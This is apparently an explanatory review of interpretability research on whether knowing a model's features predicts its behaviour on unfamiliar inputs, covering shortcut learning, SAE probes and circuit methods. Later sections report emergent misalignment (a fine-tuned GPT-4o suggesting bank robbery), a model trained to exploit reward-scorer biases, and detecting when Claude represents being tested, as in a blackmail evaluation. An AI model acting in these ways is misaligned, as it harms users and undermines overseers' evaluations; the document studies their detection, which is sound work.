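A model can fail on new inputs even if a person can read every feature it uses. Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from land birds in photographs, with equal numbers of each. The shape of the bill predicts the kind of bird correctly 80% of the time in any collection of photographs. The background (water or land) predicts it correctly 95% of the time in the training photographs, but only 10% of the time in a later collection by a photographer who looked for birds in unusual places. A fitting method limited to one feature will pick the background because it predicts better in training. The resulting model uses a single readable feature, but its accuracy falls from 95% in training to 10% on the later collection.

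Adding the bill as a second feature doesn't help. In the training data, the odds that a cue is right are 19 to 1 for the background and 4 to 1 for the bill. If the cues make their mistakes independently, the two-feature model follows the background whenever they disagree, so it gives the same answers as before. Only a model that ignores the background stays 80% accurate, and the training photographs give no reason to prefer it.

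Researchers call this reliance on a spurious feature "shortcut learning". Average accuracy on familiar data hides it, so benchmarks also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the predefined subgroup where the model does worst. On the training photographs, the background model scores 95% overall and 0% on waterbirds photographed on land. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses five such benchmarks. The spurious feature is the background in Waterbirds, a demographic trait in the face collection CelebA, and traces of how the picture was taken in a set of skin images.

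A dense model can also resist a shortcut. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), an ordinary dense image network reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after training on generated copies of the photographs with randomised backgrounds. Sparse fitting can add a risk when a stable and an unstable feature nearly duplicate each other in the training data. The lasso's choice between them is then close to arbitrary, and the model holds up when the inputs change only if the lasso picked the stable one.

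### Keeping the stable features

Sparsity does help if the features a method drops are the ones whose relation to the outcome changes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for these features by comparing several environments, such as different hospitals or experimental conditions. They call a set of features S invariant if

Pₑ(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment e

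where Y is the outcome and X_S stands for the values of the features in S. The idea is that an outcome responds to its direct causes in the same way everywhere, even if the causes themselves become more or less common. Invariant causal prediction turns this into a procedure:

1. Test every possible set of features for invariance, including the empty set.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the features that belong to every remaining set.

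Suppose people labelled the birds in two training collections of photographs by their bills. In the first collection, half the birds have a waterbird's bill and the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. In the second, both figures are 70%. The table shows the chance that a bird is labelled a waterbird.

| What we know about the photograph | First collection | Second collection | Result |
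|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 62% | Discard |
| Water in the background | 95% | 79% | Discard |
| A waterbird's bill | 80% | 80% | Keep |
| Both | 99% | 90% | Discard |

Without a waterbird's bill, the chance is 20% in both collections. Only the set containing just the bill survives, so the method reports the bill. But if waterbird bills had been equally common in both collections, the first row would show 50% for both, and the empty set would survive too. The method would then report nothing, because no feature would belong to every surviving set. It also reports nothing, barring chance errors, if all the data come from one environment.

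The method is deliberately cautious, and at a significance level of 5%, it has at most a 5% chance of reporting anything that isn't a direct cause. This guarantee requires valid tests and environments that don't change how the outcome depends on its causes. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden variable influences both the features and the outcome. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) stresses that hidden variables break invariance, and that reporting only the shared features makes the method likely to miss real causes. Testing every set of features is also slow, since 20 features form over a million sets.

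In one real example, a gene's activity varied clearly more in experiments where biologists knocked out genes than in ordinary observations. After Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, they found no significant difference between the two settings. That makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity, though other sets of genes might pass the same test.

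A stable set of features need not be the smallest possible. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, under two conditions on the environments, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the outcome and none of its effects. The direct causes alone therefore form the smallest invariant set, but a set that adds the day of the week to the bill is also invariant.

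Patel's two conditions are that the environments change the causes enough to expose sets that omit some of them, as the change in the share of waterbird bills did, and that they change the outcome's effects enough to expose sets that include those effects. Either condition can fail while the other holds. For example, if one cause pushes the outcome to its maximum, changes in the other causes no longer show in the outcome.

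The statistical tests are a more immediate problem, because the guarantee fails if a test often rejects the true set of causes. In Patel's experiments, two natural test designs rejected truly invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. The best design reduced these false rejections but didn't eliminate them.

### Do causal features travel better in practice?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 tabular prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Each data set covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. They compared models that used only the features they had chosen as causes of the outcome with models that used all the features.

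In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were more accurate than the causal models, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain. Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or found features that did no better than those the researchers selected.

The bird example shows how the first of these results can arise. A model that uses the background is more accurate than one that uses the bill as long as the background predicts the correct label more than 80% of the time. If that figure falls from 95% to 85%, dropping the background would still lower accuracy by five points. Leaving out an unstable feature therefore improves accuracy only if the shift is large.

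This doesn't explain why the causal models lost as much accuracy as the others. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that several of the causal features had an unstable relation to the outcome, while some non-causal features had a stable one. On this view, the study shows that the assumptions of causal prediction failed in these data sets, but not how causal features do when the assumptions hold. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less help to someone choosing features for a hospital, who can't assume that a causal feature is stable and has to check it in several places.

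### Removing a shortcut by hand

Sometimes a shortcut matches the label perfectly in all the available data, so no example can be used to tell the two apart. A person who can read the model's features might still recognise which ones shouldn't matter. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this with sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

A sparse feature circuit is a graph of the latents that most affect a given output, with error nodes like those in an attribution graph. Marks and colleagues estimate each latent's effect from gradients and drop those below a threshold, then do the same for the connections. They score a circuit C by

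faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m measures performance on the task, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every node held at its average. A circuit that performs as well as the whole model scores 1.

When Pythia 70M chose between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 nodes, made up of latents and error nodes, accounted for most of its performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the latents, because each error node counts as one node but contains many numbers that nobody has interpreted. They also excluded the first layers from the score because components there mostly respond to specific words.

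Their method for removing shortcuts is SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses using biographies from the Bias in Bios data set. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then found the classifier's circuit, which had 67 latents, and read passages that activated each one. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promote words associated with women, and set these 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

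The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that ignores gender should match the person's gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Profession right | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
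| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had learned gender much better than profession. SHIFT removed most of its dependence on gender without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. The gender score stayed close to 50% even after retraining, which could have brought gender back through the remaining latents. The researchers abandoned a version that used neurons instead of latents because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, the result was much worse than with latents.

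### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. In its simplest experiment, an ordinary probe trained on the biased biographies, with pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" deleted, gets 93.7% of professions right and 89.2% in the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. These figures are for layer 1. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5%.

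The same critique finds that most of SHIFT's benefit comes from latents for particular words. Removing only the 10 latents at the point where words enter the network gives 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing the other 45 gives about 84% overall but only 58.5% in the worst group. The critique attributes this result to the data set and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

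Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected and is less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones, but still thinks the argument for it holds. Deleting words works only for shortcuts made of words. It also requires someone to know about the shortcut beforehand, whereas a person reading the circuit might discover it.

Later work has improved the methods more than the evidence on this question. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matches or slightly beats SHIFT with fewer latents and much less computation, but it was tested on the same biographies. *Aligned Training* (2026) scores SAEs with a benchmark adapted from SHIFT. The benchmark removes latents for the spurious feature and measures how accurate a biased classifier becomes on balanced data. On Pythia 160M, SAEs trained with a new method scored better than standard SAEs at every sparsity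 level. On Gemma 2 2B, the standard SAEs were slightly ahead when about 110 or fewer latents were active.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes unwanted concepts during training. If d is a direction of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, removing it from an activation h leaves h − (h · d)d. The model then can't rely on that direction to fit the training data and has to learn something else. The method's weak point is the choice of directions, because the model might learn another direction that also correlates with gender. The critique of SHIFT lists this method among follow-ups with promising results on more complex data, but describes their settings as fairly toy-like. It also reports no known study that had separated concepts that matter for safety, such as giving a correct answer and giving a flattering one.

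### Probes made of latents

SHIFT relies on a person's judgement about each latent. Sparsity alone might make a detector more robust without this manual work. An ordinary linear probe assigns a weight to every number in an activation, so it has many ways to fit spurious correlations in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE latents has fewer, and if the latents correspond to real concepts, it should keep working when those correlations change.

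Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Using activations from Gemma 2 9B, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

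An SAE probe will beat the standard methods on some tasks by luck, so the study compared two imaginary users. One chose among the five standard methods by their scores on validation data, and the other could also choose SAE probes. With plentiful data, the second user picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first. Adding SAE probes also brought no average gain when there were few examples or when one class was rare. With deliberately wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

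Eight of the tasks had test data that differed systematically from the training data, for example because the researchers had translated the text. Logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than the SAE probes on these tasks, contrary to the hope that SAE probes would hold up better when the inputs change.

In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French text its AUC was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. The latent was inactive on the French phrase. It was narrower than its description but not spurious, since it tracked exactly the right phrase in English. When such a latent is inactive, a sparse detector has few others to use.

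Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether spurious latents caused the drop in performance. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the most relevant. On two shifted tasks, this raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it, so narrow latents were probably the bigger problem.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage on one data set for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the standard probes had used only the last token. When these also used the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, early gains repeatedly disappeared when the team built a stronger baseline.

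*SwordBench* (2026) finds that in image models, too, classifiers on SAE latents consistently do worse than linear probes. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on the original representation scored 0.998 out of 1 on a set of photographs, and the best combinations of latents scored 0.897. The linear classifier had more supervision, which may explain part of the difference.

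### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test closer to practical use. Their probes had to detect harmful requests to a chat model. This is difficult because users disguise such requests with jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safeguards.

They trained on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, and some paired a harmful-looking text with a harmless instruction, such as counting its words. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other data sets and used different jailbreaks and harmless instructions. Prompts with harmless instructions are hard to classify because a detector that reacts to alarming words will flag even a request to put a harmful-looking text in capitals.

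The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on new ones. The best single latent did worse on both. Probes with five or more latents were close to perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well, so the sparse probes overfitted. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had seen too little real chat and trained them further on conversations, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

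Part of the loss occurs before anyone selects latents, because the SAE evidently discards information that hardly matters until the inputs change. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for new ones. After the extra training on chat, the gap for new prompts was still 0.039.

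After these results and similar ones elsewhere, including the finding in *AxBench* that prompting outperformed SAE steering, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It was pleasantly surprised by the linear probes, which need so little compute that they can monitor a model in use.

Linear probes don't always transfer this well. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 data sets at a time and tested them on a 29th. The best average AUC was 0.918, down from 0.998 on familiar data. One cause, according to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), is new combinations of known features in a network with superposition.

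The three directions in a plane from the earlier example illustrate this. Suppose a probe for the first feature is trained on only two kinds of example. In one, the first and second features are active, giving the activation (0.5, 0.87) and the label "yes". In the other, the second and third are active, giving (−1, 0) and the label "no". A new input then activates the first and third features, giving (0.5, −0.87). The correct label is "yes", because the first feature is present. But the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the new point is as far from the "yes" example as from the "no" example, and a probe that draws its line midway between those two can't classify it.

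A method that identified which features are active would answer correctly if it had the right feature directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that existing SAEs also fail on new combinations, but it argues for better sparse coding rather than a return to linear probes. This is a reason to keep working on sparse coding, but it does not support probes built from today's SAEs.

### Detecting and discovering

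The SAEs also helped the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. While looking at which latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, while all the harmful prompts were instructions. The team removed this and other shortcuts from the data before comparing the probes, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. The published comparison therefore understates what the SAEs contributed.

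Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found problems in two data sets by examining SAE latents. In the first, a latent for punctuation distinguished human from ChatGPT text surprisingly well, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. In the second, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels, and those labels were often wrong. Looking at the text that most activates an ordinary probe can also reveal both problems, without an SAE. But an SAE offers many latents to inspect, often with descriptions already written, whereas a probe gives only one direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise accept that a reusable set of latents can support exploration even if it has no advantage in predicting something already defined.

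Marks objects that the probe experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. Marks sees no strong reason to have expected better generalisation, and even a perfect SAE, with readable latents and nothing missing, might not give better sparse probes. A fairer test would let a person choose which latents to allow or forbid, as in SHIFT. One of the DeepMind researchers replies that a slightly worse SAE probe would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. The "living room" latent supports this reply, since a perfect SAE would presumably have had a latent for the French phrase or for the idea in any language.

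They also disagree about where such methods could be most valuable. Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest in cases where the problem is known but nobody can collect data that isolate it. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it expects its human judge to believe, and the two agree whenever the judge is right. Another participant in the exchange doubts that such cases would arise often, because people could put the effort they now spend on interpretability into creating the missing data. This is clearly possible in the example of professors and nurses, because researchers can find data on male nurses. To tell which kind of answer a model is giving, researchers would need examples where they know the judge is wrong, and these become harder to get as models take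 on questions that people can't check.

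## Can knowing a model's features predict what it does on unfamiliar inputs?

When people can't check a model's answers to new questions, it would help to predict those answers from how the model handles familiar questions. To test such a prediction fairly, researchers look inside the model only on data like its training data, commit to a prediction about some other kind of input, and only then run the model on that input. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply this standard to interpretability and say its claims should also be falsifiable and reproducible.

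One of their examples is a model that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever the model writes "el". The neuron may respond to doctors or to men, and text like the training data can't show which. But the two explanations predict different activity on "The doctor finished her shift", so running the model on that sentence can show that one of them is wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models train, recommends the same kind of test, with new inputs on which the supposed mechanism should still work but shortcuts that could produce the same behavior should fail.

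### Two rules for brackets

Li and colleagues used this order with their 270 small networks. The networks learned to accept or reject strings of parentheses from examples on which a counting rule and a nesting rule always agree. They had one to three layers and varied in number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The 1,000 test strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were wrongly nested, so a network that counts should accept them all and one that checks nesting should reject them all.

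Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted all the test strings, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and many fell in between. Another 18, all with a single layer, accepted exactly those that began with an opening parenthesis. These networks can't have used that rule on familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

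To forecast which rule a network would follow, they looked for signs that it kept track of nesting. The string "())(" shows what there is to track:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings minus closings so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A string breaks the nesting rule if this count ever falls below zero, as it does here at the third symbol. At the end of a string, some attention heads attended more to every position where the count was below zero than to any other position, or did the reverse. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

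They expected networks with a hierarchical head to apply the nesting rule to the test strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. The absence of a hierarchical head was weaker evidence, because about a third of the networks that rejected most test strings didn't have one.

Li and colleagues also compared this forecast on held-out networks with one that used general statistics of the attention patterns and one that used only the training settings. The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

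| Forecast based on | Held-out networks, settings seen before | Held-out networks, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a network learns, so for someone with records of similar networks, these settings predicted behavior on the test strings better than the heads did. The heads still added information, because among networks with the same settings, those with a hierarchical head tended to follow the nesting rule more closely. When the combination of settings was new, the settings alone were hardly better than guessing.

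The researchers repeated the test with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The models had learned from sentences in which moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the right answer. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", that rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" A model that follows grammatical structure instead moves "does", the main verb's auxiliary. Of the models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% followed the structure. That is modestly higher than the rate for all 79 models, which the published figures imply was about 67%.

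### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the parenthesis networks used these heads to apply the nesting rule. They erased any attention pattern by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, then measured how many test strings the networks still rejected.

The effect of removing the attention patterns depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the positions below zero. Networks with these heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings when the patterns were removed, as expected if the heads supported the rule. Sign-matching heads attend to the positions below zero only if the string also ends below zero, and otherwise attend to the rest. Networks with these heads became better at rejecting badly nested strings when the patterns were removed. The presence of sign-matching heads predicted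 that a network would follow the nesting rule just as well as the presence of violation-detecting heads did, even though sign-matching heads interfered with the rule.

A feature can help predict a model's behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues compare their method to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair would not change that response, but hair colour can still help predict it. Sign-matching heads could similarly be a side effect of learning to track nesting, or a part that malfunctions on new strings. In the language models, removing the heads that attended to the main auxiliary changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

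The experiment also casts doubt on ablation as a way to find out what will matter on new data. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on the test strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. One possible reason is that networks have backups that work on familiar strings but fail on others. Some heads also changed their behaviour. A quarter of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to the positions below zero on the test strings, so a correct description of a head on familiar data was sometimes wrong on new data.

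Lee and colleagues judge that attention patterns fail all three of their standards, including predictiveness. Li and colleagues' results are a counterexample, at least for small networks. But Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and could check on hundreds of networks that the attention heads were informative. Someone studying one large model without knowing which rules it might have learned has neither advantage.

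### Causal features and correct answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behavior. Working mainly with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they tried to predict whether each of its answers would be right. For each of five tasks, they changed the prompts in two ways that shouldn't matter, such as adding typos or replacing the dollar sign. Every change made the model less accurate, in one case lowering its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

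In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "Then, Mary and John were working at the shop. John decided to give a drink to" and has to supply the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had identified an intermediate variable in how models do this, which records whether the right name came first or second. Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed that variable properly:

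1. Using familiar sentences that the model completes correctly, find the directions in its activations that carry the variable. Copying the activation along these directions from one sentence to another should change the answer accordingly.
2. Run the model on the new sentence and copy its activation along those directions into several familiar sentences.
3. Count how often the answer is the one the copied variable calls for. In the example, Mary came first, so a familiar sentence about Alice and Bob should now end with "Alice".

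The share of successes serves as the forecast of whether the model's answer to the new sentence is right. Huang and colleagues compared it with the model's own confidence, measured by its output token probabilities, and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the prompt's last token. The table shows one change per task and the best version of each method. The first number in each pair is the AUC on familiar prompts, and the second is for changed ones.

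| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Another currency symbol | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Which name isn't repeated? | Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? | Labels in Japanese | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | A misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
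| Avoid identifying Harry Potter passages | A reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The probe does very well on prices, but not when the currency symbol changes. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and it kept predicting well as one shift grew larger. When the two worked examples in the city prompt came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and simulation and the best confidence score both had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's AUC fell to 0.74, while simulation's AUC stayed at 0.93.

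Some of this advantage comes from the method rather than the features. It is fairer to compare probes of the same kind trained in different places. Averaged over the ten changes, their AUC is 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 on the last token and 0.68 on activations with no known causal role in the task. In two of the tasks the causal variable is at the last token, which narrows the gap between the first two scores. Causal features therefore seem to predict better under shift, though the advantage is smaller than in the best results.

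I see no conflict between these numbers and Li and colleagues' results, because the two groups were forecasting different things.

Li and colleagues used only familiar inputs to predict which rule a whole network would follow. Huang and colleagues predicted whether a single answer was right, which required running the model on the new input and reading its activations. A side effect of learning to track nesting can reveal which rule a network learned, but it may not help much in predicting whether the network applied that rule correctly to a given string.

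Li and colleagues' sign-matching heads show that features without a causal role can also be predictive. Huang and colleagues found that a causal role is not enough to make a feature predictive. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Their method also requires someone to know how the model solves the task. The exam questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except their multiple-choice format, and on familiar versions of these, simulation did slightly worse than confidence.

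### When a simplified model stops matching

Researchers often study a simplified version of a network in the hope that it will behave like the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does, using two-layer transformers that had learned to close 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They reduced the second layer's keys and queries to the few dimensions along which these vectors varied most, then compared the simplified networks with the originals.

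With as few as four dimensions, the simplified networks gave nearly the same answers as the originals on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements they often disagreed with the originals, which were still almost perfect, so relying on the simplified versions would have meant underestimating the originals. Another simplification made an attention head attend only to its top-ranked position. It matched the original on new arrangements but not on deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version did slightly better. A simplified description can therefore match the original model on one kind of new input but not on another.

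The problem also appeared in larger networks trained to predict Java code character by character. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original on cases the original got right. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in the Java code made no noticeable difference. Agreement fell most when they simplified a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the code. When the network had to repeat a word, simplifying this head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

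Friedman and colleagues think the simplified bracket networks kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that matter on new strings. For example, suppose a network's activation has two parts, a and b, and the network answers "yes" only if a + 30b is positive. On familiar inputs, either a is 10 and b is 0.5, or a is −10 and b is −0.5. A description that drops b preserves over 99% of the variance and gets every answer right on these inputs. On a new input with a = 10 and b = −0.5, the sum is −5, so the network answers "no" but the description predicts "yes".

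More generally, we can write a model's output as

M(x) = D(x) + R(x)

where D is the description and R is everything it leaves out. A complete description has no remainder, so it predicts the output for every input. The model's own weights are such a description, but using them just means running the model, which is little help to someone who can't list the inputs in advance. A shorter description that fits familiar data shows only that R is small *there*. If someone could prove that R never exceeds some limit r, then a yes-or-no answer that depends on the sign of M would be certain wherever D is further than r from zero. A good fit on familiar data doesn't provide that limit. The SAE reconstructions in Google DeepMind's test of harmful requests show the danger, since they cost a dense probe almost nothing on familiar prompts and much more on new ones.

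A partial description of a model can predict its behavior well if it includes the part that will fail. OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit leaves out most of its network, but it correctly predicted errors on long lists because it includes the average that the network relies on. Li and colleagues mention a similar case from 2026, in which Gurnee and colleagues used a model's attention patterns to construct a "visual illusion" that made the model fail in a specific way.

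### Persona latents

After fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, a large language model may give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject. When a user needed money quickly, a version fine-tuned only on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

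Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was one they call "toxic persona". Raising it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions.

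This latent was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, and its rise on the test questions separated those models from the aligned ones. In some cases it also signalled that a training procedure would cause misalignment before their ordinary evaluation of sampled answers detected any, which is the closest this work comes to a forecast. The separation is weaker evidence, because they chose the latent partly for its rise on the same questions in nine of the misaligned models. A stricter test would fix the latent and a threshold, then apply them to new training runs before anyone knows the outcome.

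The basic finding has held up in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also bring misaligned models back to nearly their original rate of misalignment. When they traced the latents to a million web documents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results show that the latents can be used to control the behaviour, but not that someone could have predicted it from them.

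### Describing activations in words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic explain activations with ordinary text instead of a sparse list of features. One copy of a language model receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second copy reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

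That objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers start by training both copies on summaries that Claude wrote, and they penalise the writer for drifting too far from its starting point. The text became more informative over training, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on these tests too, so the scores don't show that the method works better than reading the prompt.

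Its best results came from investigating puzzling behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and later found some. This prediction could have turned out wrong, but it concerned the training data rather than new inputs.

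They also used the descriptions to detect when Opus 4.6 represents that someone is testing it. For each transcript, they sampled 50 tokens and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. As expected, the share of flagged transcripts rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested, fell when they steered it away, and stayed the same or fell when they made test prompts more realistic. The method also missed cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model mentioned being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged.

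In a harder test, an AI agent had to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers. Agents with these text descriptions could identify this as the root cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The comparison isn't quite even, because the SAE learned from general text that never mentioned the biases, whereas the description writer started as a copy of the audited model and so already had some knowledge of them.

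The descriptions often contain false details. For one text about Korean history, they named a source on the subject that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes that recur across several tokens more than specific claims. The choice of layer also matters, since descriptions from a later layer of the audited model never mentioned the scoring system. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so covering a long transcript is impractical.

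The main limit for forecasting is that each description covers one activation on an input the model has already read. It doesn't reveal the procedure the model would apply to other inputs. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) targets behaviour more directly by training one network to compress activations into a sparse list of concepts and another to answer questions about the model from that list alone. The system can detect jailbreaks and hints the model used secretly, but it too requires running the model on the input in question.

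### The missing test at frontier scale

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition that comes close to the test the strongest models still need. Competitors would be given an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved correctly, and would predict whether the model will still be right on most variants of the problem, such as a geometry question with different side lengths. The organisers plan to use 180 problems and at least eight leading models, and to keep 30 of the problems secret for the final scoring.

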